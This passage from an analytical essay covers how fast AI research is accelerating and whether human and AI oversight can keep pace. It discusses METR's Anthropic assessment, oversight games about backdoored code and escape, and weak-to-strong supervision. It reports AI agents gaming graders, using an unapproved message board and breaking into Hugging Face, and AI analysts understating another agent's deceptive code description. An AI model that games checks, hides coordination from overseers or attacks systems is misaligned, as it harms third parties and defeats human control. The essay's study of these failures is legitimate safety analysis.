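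A reader replying to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compares people to eighteenth-century aristocrats, who might have delayed their decline by stopping the industrial revolution. In the 1870s, a few thousand families still owned most of Britain's land, but industry had become a larger source of wealth. In 1911, Parliament ended the House of Lords' power to veto budgets. Landowners had long dominated that chamber. The reader suggests that a peaceful loss of human control might be acceptable if AI systems deserve the future as much as human children do. The reader is questioning whether people should mind losing control, and accepts that they could lose it while remaining rich.

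Capital could also leave most people without influence long before AI owned any of it. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that people with few savings when AGI arrives might be unable to support themselves, and that inequality could rise sharply even if many well-paid jobs remained. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that the cost of training and running AI has already concentrated capital further.

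Governments could respond by redistributing income or ownership. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income from AI's profits, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns. *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for spreading ownership before a few well-connected people hold most of the gains. It proposes, for example, that companies with federal support and enough AI in their business should have to give their workers shares.

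These policies could pay people the same amount and still give them very different amounts of control. Someone who receives a monthly payment has no vote on how a data centre operates. If a public fund owns the data centre, the officials who run the fund vote, and citizens can influence them only through elections. If citizens own voting shares directly, they can replace the managers, provided they can find out what the managers and their AI systems are doing.

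## How fast AI is improving, and whether the speed-up can last

The speed argument holds only if AI keeps improving until it is far more capable than people with their tools and institutions. Overseers and governments would have time to catch up if progress slowed soon, but they might have only a few years if each advance made the next one come faster. Public tests show how fast AI has been improving, but AI companies have the best evidence about what comes next, and outsiders have seen only part of it.

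### How long a task AI can finish

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, by testing it on tasks that people have also tried. A task's length is how long it took the people who succeeded at it. METR then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of 12 hours a year after that. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of this task length, or horizon, at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Anthropic's more recent figure is four months. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four raises a year's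 growth from 3.3-fold to 8-fold.

The time horizon of any one model is much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate. METR, where Cotra works, had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them. The best models could also do nearly all the tasks in the test. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, and METR could measure little beyond that without new tasks.

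In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons and their doubling time to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the time between doublings stays the same. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled testers. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for most people, and horizons would be growing faster than the trend suggests.

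METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI most easily on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in coding and mathematics. The four-month doubling time describes work of that kind, and nobody has a comparable figure for judgement.

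### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Time horizons cannot show whether AI is speeding up its own development. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave the team free use of its models.

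The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brings about as much progress as two years did before. The index rises roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute, so if effective compute used to grow tenfold a year, it would now grow about 80-fold.

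Other analyses of the same data give a speed-up of between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

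METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the first part of the speed-up in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). AI systems were not yet making major contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, though researchers told METR about "signs of life".

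*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* offers a less dramatic explanation: Mythos Preview made a single jump because it was larger and used more compute than earlier models. Progress might then return to a slower pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the released models alone could fit this explanation, but points out that Anthropic's unreleased models do not. The Chinese-language report *Anthropic Makes a Rare Disclosure of Its Loss Curves* (Jiqizhixin, 2026) describes three such models, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above the best publicly available Claude model.

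Compute also explains less of the recent growth in capability than it seemed to. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of that growth. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, which is less than most outsiders had estimated. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

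Outsiders have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers go faster. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

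The assessment did reveal an estimate that Anthropic's public reporting had obscured. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

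### From doubled progress to tenfold research labour

If AI progress is twice as fast, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates a factor of about ten, using only the public part of METR's assessment.

Cotra first measures AI progress by effective compute, which combines training compute and algorithmic progress. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so better algorithms must supply all the extra growth. If compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, doubling the total to four units requires algorithms to contribute three, so algorithmic progress must become three times as fast. If compute contributed only half as much as algorithms, algorithmic progress must become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the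 speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The next step concerns how researchers find better algorithms, which takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to increase fourfold to double the pace of algorithmic progress and ninefold to triple it.

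Finally, Cotra assumes that good ideas get harder to find, and that faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. Hiring and new chips made up for this at the old pace. After several months at the new pace, AI has to supply ever more labour to keep progress from slowing again, which brings the estimate to about ten. Cotra compares this to every researcher at Anthropic living ten days for each day that passes outside. That would be far more useful than giving each researcher a team of ten, because a large team spends much of its time coordinating.

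The estimate depends heavily on its starting point. The table applies the first two steps to METR's figures and leaves out the correction for harder ideas.

| Overall progress, compared with the earlier rate | Labour needed if chips and algorithms used to contribute equally | Labour needed if algorithms contributed nearly everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers) | 3.2 times | 2 times |
| 1.9 (Anthropic) | 7.8 times | 3.6 times |
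| 2.8 (top of the interval) | 21 times | 7.8 times |

Kaplan's account of algorithmic progress makes the right-hand column more plausible than it was when Cotra wrote. If AI also caused only 80% of the acceleration, the figures in the middle row drop to about six and three. These results assume that labour and experiments matter equally, and they could be higher or lower without that assumption. If labour counted for only a third, a threefold speed-up would need 27 times as much labour. But AI may also reduce the computing power that experiments need, and less extra labour would then be enough.

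### Evidence from Anthropic's staff and models

Cotra notes that an estimate of ten is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls in October 2026, some put their speed-up as high as 12, though METR gave these answers little weight because respondents had not thought about them for long. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the typical respondent reported producing four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

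People can mean different things by such numbers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict test of a fourfold gain, which is whether Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but did all their work, including meetings, four times as fast. The author thinks it very unlikely that the company's AI passes this test. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. In METR's own survey of technical workers, respondents thought AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and they predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

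The amount of code is easier to count. Kwa argues that Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per person implies that researchers get at least twice as much done, if the code is as good as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Anthropic also tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking for the fastest version that still works. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

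In another experiment, AI agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

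Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the sample included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the result shows that Claude is improving but not that it has better judgement than the researchers.

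The gains are therefore largest where someone else has set the goal. Anthropic argues that these gains are enough for a large speed-up, because most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Good judgement would matter less in that kind of work, though people still have to decide what to scale up.

### When acceleration sustains itself

AI can make research faster without setting off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue even with no more researchers or chips. In their model, this happens when

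R × E × C > 1

where R is the return to research, E is how much research effort responds to AI capability, and C is how much AI capability responds to better algorithms.

R is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so R is about 1. C is the number of points the Epoch Capabilities Index rises when effective compute becomes 2.7 times as large, which is about 6.5. E is the percentage increase in research effort from one extra point on the index. With these values of R and C, acceleration sustains itself if E is more than about 15%.

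To estimate E, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in 2025, AI gave engineers no clear advantage. If it later made them four times as productive, each point added about 9%. The product is then

1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

and acceleration does not sustain itself. If each point added 20% instead, the product would be 1.3 and acceleration would.

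A product of 0.6 still speeds up progress a great deal. Each improvement leads to another one 60% as large, and so on, so the total is 2.5 times the first improvement. If a company keeps adding people and chips at the old rate, feedback of this strength could eventually make algorithms improve at least 2.5 times as fast as they would without it. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled is therefore consistent with a feedback loop below the threshold. With a product of 1.3, each improvement would lead to a larger one until something else limited progress.

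Small changes in the inputs can move the result across the threshold. Chan and colleagues' September paper on an intelligence explosion uses returns to research (R) of about 1.2 to 1.9. Those values would lower the threshold from 15% to between 13% and 8%, and with an R of 1.9, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But research effort may be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort now grows fivefold a year and algorithms still improve threefold, R is only 0.68 and the threshold rises to about 23%.

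E is the hardest part to measure, and it is probably rising. The estimate that engineers are four times as productive is probably too high, and engineering is only part of research. But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably add more per point than the early ones did. If the staff polls were right and productivity tripled from 4 to 12 between March and October 2026, the increase would exceed 15% per point unless the index had risen by more than about seven points. The polls are too casual to settle this, but they show how quickly the answer could change.

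### Bottlenecks that could slow AI down

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Some possible bottlenecks would take more than a year to show up.

Computing power for experiments is the most obvious limit. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Nobody knows how far AI agents could make up for a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments and making code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues discuss an attempt to measure this, which they describe as inconclusive.

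Some algorithms also help only when a company has enough compute to use them. In an extreme example, Cunningham and colleagues write capability as

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 then does nothing until the company gets more chips. Past algorithms have helped large models more than small ones, which fits this picture. But researchers knew that computing power was growing, so they may simply have looked for algorithms that would use it.

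Companies keep buying chips. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. More capable AI brings in more money, which pays for more chips and data, and these speed up progress again. This loop is slower than the one in which AI improves algorithms, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. A training run that takes ten weeks also delays the next one by ten weeks, no matter how many AI researchers are waiting for the result.

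AI companies could run short of data too. Beren Millidge, a researcher whom Cunningham and colleagues quote, thinks most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Companies can remove bad text from their training data only once. But they can keep making new exercises for the later stages of training, and AI could help design them. Writing exercises is easier when a computer can mark the answers, so a data shortage would probably slow progress in judgement more than in coding.

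The feedback loop depends only on the abilities that help AI research, so AI could rapidly become better at coding and mathematics while other skills improved slowly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and that none met the standard it expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two score about the same on Epoch's index. On research tasks, the models tended to accept their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

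An AI that was brilliant at code but poor at politics would be less able to take over a country than one that was good at both. But it could still break into computers, and people would have trouble finding flaws in the code it wrote.

### Whether ideas get harder too quickly

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that self-improving AI is unlikely to accelerate for long. The easiest discoveries come first, so later ones take more work. Any slow step can hold back the whole process, and physical limits eventually stop growth. He also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources put into it.

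Thorstad uses computer chips as one example. Engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the 2010s this took roughly 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who calculated this, also found that research productivity had fallen in farming and medicine, so steady progress in each field required more and more research. Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess ratings and similar measures.

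Cunningham and colleagues accept that ideas get harder to find and already account for this in their R. In every industry they cite, the effect of new ideas on later ones is too weak to sustain acceleration on its own. AI adds a second effect by increasing the number and quality of researchers. The number of human chip researchers took about four decades to grow 18-fold, but an AI company can add workers whenever it gets more chips or makes its models cheaper to run. The growing difficulty of finding ideas would therefore stop the acceleration only if it outpaced the growth of this workforce.

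Ord's comparison showed that the same gains in chess look exponential on a different scale. Thorstad is more persuasive when he asks for strong evidence before believing in many years of acceleration. METR has measured one year of it at one company. Some parts of AI research may also have little room for improvement. For example, training software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

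Even if Thorstad is right about the long run, AI could improve very quickly for several years first. The assisted overseer with a tenfold margin lost control after 3.7 years of AI doubling every four months, even though the doubling never sped up. A slowdown would prevent this only if it came early enough or left overseers time to improve their tools.

### Signs of compounding or fading by 2028

Time horizons alone will not soon show whether the acceleration is compounding. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will be 8 times as long in a year. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it will be about 10 times as long. METR could not detect a difference that small, because the upper end of its range for Opus 4.6 was more than 12 times the lower end. After two years, the horizon would be 64 times as long in the first case and about 415 times as long in the second,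 and METR could probably detect that difference if it had long enough tasks. If the horizon instead doubled every seven months, it would be only about 11 times as long after two years.

Several measurements together could give an earlier answer. The values in the last two columns are illustrative.

| Measurement | Latest reading | Would suggest compounding | Would suggest fading |
|---|---|---|---|
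| Doubling time of METR's time horizon | About 4 months | Under 3 months and falling | Back to 7 months |
| Growth of Anthropic's index compared with the rate before October 2025 | 1.9 | 3 and rising | Close to 1 |
| The same comparison for all developers | 1.4 | 2 or more | Close to 1 |
| Extra research effort per index point | About 9% | Well above 15% | Flat or falling |
| Tests that AI designs for METR | None useful | METR uses some regularly | Still none useful |

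If Anthropic's figure stayed near 1.9 for another two years, AI would be improving faster, but without the speed-up causing further speed-up. Test scores can also mislead when models get close to full marks, which METR says is happening with Anthropic's tests.

Pretraining loss avoids that problem. It measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks. OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, and Kaplan published Anthropic's in December. Both companies are discussing loss as a possible basis for limits on development. But pretraining loss leaves out everything models learn in later training, including much of their skill at coding and mathematics.

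AI companies still keep the most informative measurements private. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, what share of new technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI agents. Whitfill and Cunningham think the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part of the calculation. A company could measure this effect by giving randomly chosen teams a new model while others kept the old one, then comparing what they achieved. A much cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would show whether experiments are the bottleneck.

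Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much research AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how the company allocates computing power. These measurements would cover part of the list, but they would not show how fast the algorithms are improving, which is information Anthropic removed from METR's assessment to avoid helping its rivals. Evaluators with full access could instead publish only the product of R, E and C every few months. Governments could then see how close a company was to the threshold without competitors learning how it got there.

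## Whether checking can keep pace with capability

Some people expect AI tools to keep humans in charge, and others expect institutions to do it. Both groups assume that someone can tell good work from bad. A programmer has to recognise an AI assistant's mistakes, and an auditor has to recognise a broken rule. Neither has to match the AI system's ability if checking an answer takes less ability than finding it. In the assisted-overseer model, control lasts if overseers' ability grows at least as fast as the ability that safe checking requires, so whether it lasts depends largely on how much harder checking becomes as AI improves.

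### Why a proof is easier to check than to find

In 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a 21-digit number, equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He said finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone who can multiply can check them by hand in under an hour, and the check would be no harder if a superintelligence had found them.

Computers can check whole proofs in a similar way. Mathematicians write each step in the formal language of a proof assistant, such as Lean. A small part of the program, called the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A correct kernel will reject a false theorem no matter how many mistakes a person or an AI system makes while writing the proof. Experts have to trust the kernel, but it is short enough for them to read, and it doesn't need to grow as provers become more capable. This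 puts s close to 0 in the assisted-overseer model.

Human referees find long proofs much harder to check. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Twelve referees studied it for years and said they were 99% certain that it was correct. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to rewrite the proof so that a computer could check it. Checking is therefore easy only once someone has written the proof formally. An AI system can write the formal proof, since the proof checker would catch its errors.

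Engineers can also prove that some software does what its specification says. In 2009, a team in Australia did this for seL4, the core of an operating system. seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years.

### Where checking stops being easy

A proof checker's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. In DeepMind's contest, agents passed off unproved conjectures as trivial statements, and the grader accepted them. People still have to read the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

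For most work, nobody can write such a statement, because things like a good school or a fair rent policy have no formal definition. Judging a ten-year plan for a health service may take nearly as much knowledge as writing it, and the results take ten years to arrive. Overseers can measure something simpler, such as waiting times, but an AI system could game that measure, as in Christiano's example of reported crimes.

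Hidden flaws are also difficult because a program can pass any number of tests and still be faulty, even though one wrong answer would prove the fault. Suppose a program takes two whole numbers, each with about 4.3 billion possible values, and gives a wrong answer for a single pair. A billion random tests would have about a one-in-18-billion chance of finding it. Ordinary tests catch most accidental faults because those usually affect many inputs, but a fault planted on purpose might affect only one.

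Checking an AI system is much easier when the system has no reason to hide anything, so oversight depends partly on alignment. The system's aims can themselves be a hidden flaw, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

### How overseers do against stronger models

Engels and colleagues used games between AI models to measure how oversight changes with ability. One model, the overseer, tries to catch or stop an opponent. Every model played both roles against the others, and the results gave it a separate rating for each role. The ratings work like chess ratings. If the overseer is rated D points below its opponent, its chance of success is

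chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

The chance is 50% when the two are level, 24% at a gap of 200 points, 9% at 400 and 1% at 800.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with general ability, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected that in any game, models below some minimum ability would be unable to play, models above it would improve steadily, and beyond some maximum, extra ability would no longer help. They found this pattern in a simple counting game, where models stopped improving once they had discovered the winning strategy. A maximum is good for oversight, because nobody can outplay an overseer who already plays perfectly. But their estimates for the other four games assume that no maximum exists.

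| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers identify the player secretly working against them | Helps both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side after two models argue | Helps judges but not debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots code with a hidden harmful function | Helps attackers more than reviewers | 10.0% |
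| Wargames | A monitor stops a fictional AI from escaping | Helps monitors but not the fictional AI | 9.4% |

The gap in the last column is the difference in general ability between overseers and their opponents. Overseers appear to do better in Debate, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Success generally falls further as the gap grows. The design of the task also matters. If both sides improved together, overseers would succeed more often in Debate and Wargames, where stronger opponents did no better than weaker ones, but less often in Backdoor Code.

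These percentages come from curves fitted to the results and are less reliable than they look. In the actual Backdoor Code games, the strongest attackers did not win significantly more than half the time, even against the weakest reviewers. Stronger attackers won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker attackers. The models date from early 2025 or before and were playing roles assigned by a prompt. In Wargames, they only described an escape. Real systems could be easier or harder to oversee than the models in these games.

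### What chains of overseers achieve

The estimates in the table already assume that developers use the best possible chain of overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the final system is 800 points more able than the first overseer, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to both of a model's ratings. The formula then gives these results, depending on how much the task favours the overseer when both sides are equally able:

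| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | Success in one step | Success with the best chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% (one step) |
| 400 points | 9% | 33% (four steps) |
| 800 points | 50% | 88% (five steps) |

Chains of oversight help when the task already favours the overseer. When the task is evenly balanced, they make oversight less reliable, because each extra step can fail. Developers would therefore gain more from finding tasks that favour overseers, such as proofs, than from adding steps.

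An 88% chance of success is still far below the standards for other dangerous technologies. The United States requires the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 a year. Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if developers have to repeat the whole process and any failure is permanent. The time until the chance of still being in control falls to half is

half-life = τ × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

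where p is the chance of failure each time and τ is the interval between repetitions. If p is 10%, the half-life is 6.6 repetitions. That is six and a half years if developers repeat the process once a year, but only 13 months if they do it every two months. Faster improvement therefore shortens the half-life even if each check is as reliable as before. At a failure chance of one in 10,000, the half-life would be about 6,900 repetitions, so the pace would hardly matter.

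Failures need not be permanent while AI systems are still weak enough for people to shut them down and repair the damage. The calculation applies better to a later period, when a single failure could be permanent.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Overseers also shape AI systems by training them, and they will have to do this even when they are less capable than the system. In Anthropic's experiment with a weak AI model supervising a stronger one, the weak model stands in for people. It makes mistakes, so a student that merely copied it would be no better than its teacher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) measures how much better the student does:

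gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the student would get 80% if it trained on the correct answers. If the student instead trains on the teacher's answers and gets 75%, it has recovered three quarters of the 20-point gap.

By this measure, the two human researchers reached 23% and the AI agents 97% when the task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The researchers had worked on four known methods, while the agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, ran their own experiments for five days and shared their findings. Their best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. Their second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding performance worse.

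*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a trial of one of the agents' methods on a full-sized model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The method had recovered 78% of the performance gap between the small models, but it raised Sonnet 4's score by only half a point, which could have been chance. The agents' methods tended to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with. Wen and colleagues tried only one method in one simple form, so a better version might still work.

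The experiment was also easier than real oversight in two ways. The researchers had an answer key, so a computer could score every idea, but nobody will have a key for questions that only a superhuman system can answer. And the student had no reason to mislead its teacher.

Even with an answer key, people had to inspect the work. On mathematics questions, one agent ignored the teacher and told the student to choose whichever answer was most common. This raised the score but showed nothing about how a weak teacher can teach a strong student. The researchers noticed and disqualified such entries. Wen and colleagues found that limiting scored attempts prevented this behaviour only under a very strict limit of around ten attempts in hundreds of hours of work.

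Anthropic concludes that the main bottleneck in alignment research could shift from having ideas to evaluating them. It warns that AI systems might eventually produce an "alien science" that people cannot verify. In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train other models to do better on public tests for failures such as deception and flattery. AI can speed up alignment research wherever such tests exist, but a better score makes people safer only if the test measures the right thing.

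### More code than people can review

The same shift from doing to checking has already reached Anthropic's programmers. They ship eight times as much code as before, so someone who used to spend an hour a day on review would need the whole working day to review all of it with the same care. Human review became a bottleneck, and Claude now reviews the changes too.

According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the company says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the tool. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

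Long before AI, large programs were too complex for any one person to understand fully, but each part usually had an author who could explain it. If Claude both writes and reviews a part, there may be nobody who can explain it. The team can still test the program and undo a change that causes trouble, which is enough for most faults in a programming tool. These safeguards are less reassuring for code that trains or monitors the next AI model, where a fault could go unnoticed for longer and affect every later check.

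### When people noticed the Hugging Face attack

Oversight means acting on a check as well as making it, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much time can pass between the two. OpenAI has published the dates of its response:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using an unapproved message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handle the later incidents do not realise its significance |
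| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | A second alert follows the failure of a shared service | OpenAI repairs the service and resumes testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI asks the next day whether its own data are affected |
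| 19 July | A third alert | OpenAI starts stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack | It tells Hugging Face, and informs the public on 21 July |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that the agents' activity had already dropped on 12 July, because many of their runs ended at the same time for reasons METR could not establish. The attack had therefore ended six days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests.

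The agents moved much faster than this. More than 50 joined a new message board within a few hours of its first message on 8 July, and about 700 took part in the attack. On 11 and 12 July, they went from running code on one of Hugging Face's servers to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours, so someone who checked once a day could have missed the whole advance.

Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. The dates support this only in part. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs about six weeks before the attack, and the June alert came two weeks before it. The staff had enough information to stop the test, but they did not understand what it meant or did not pass it to people who would have understood it. A more capable monitor would have helped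 little if staff had treated its alerts the same way.

This kind of failure is easier to correct than a lack of ability. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its products have, and it could set certain alerts to stop a test automatically, as exchanges halt trading. That would interrupt some harmless tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that safeguards have to operate at the speed of the agents.

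### Whether AI checkers can be trusted

People could not have read all the records of the attack. METR and Redwood Research had three investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to analyze, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If the transcripts averaged one million tokens, one person reading full time would need about 30 years to finish them. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages.

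METR found these AI analysts unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But without AI, an investigation like this would have been impossible in the time available.

The analysts also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They often adopted the point of view of the agents they were investigating. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst did not make clear that the description was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the change. METR did not catch an analyst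 lying, but could not rule out that one had.

A second opinion from the same model may therefore add little. Suppose a share c of flaws lies in a blind spot that all the checkers have in common, and each checker independently misses a share m of the rest. With n checkers, the share of flaws that all of them miss is

missed = c + (1 − c) × mⁿ

Suppose 5% of flaws escape every checker, and each checker independently misses 20% of the rest. One checker then misses 24% of all flaws, two together miss about 9%, and three miss about 6%. A thousand checkers would still miss 5%.

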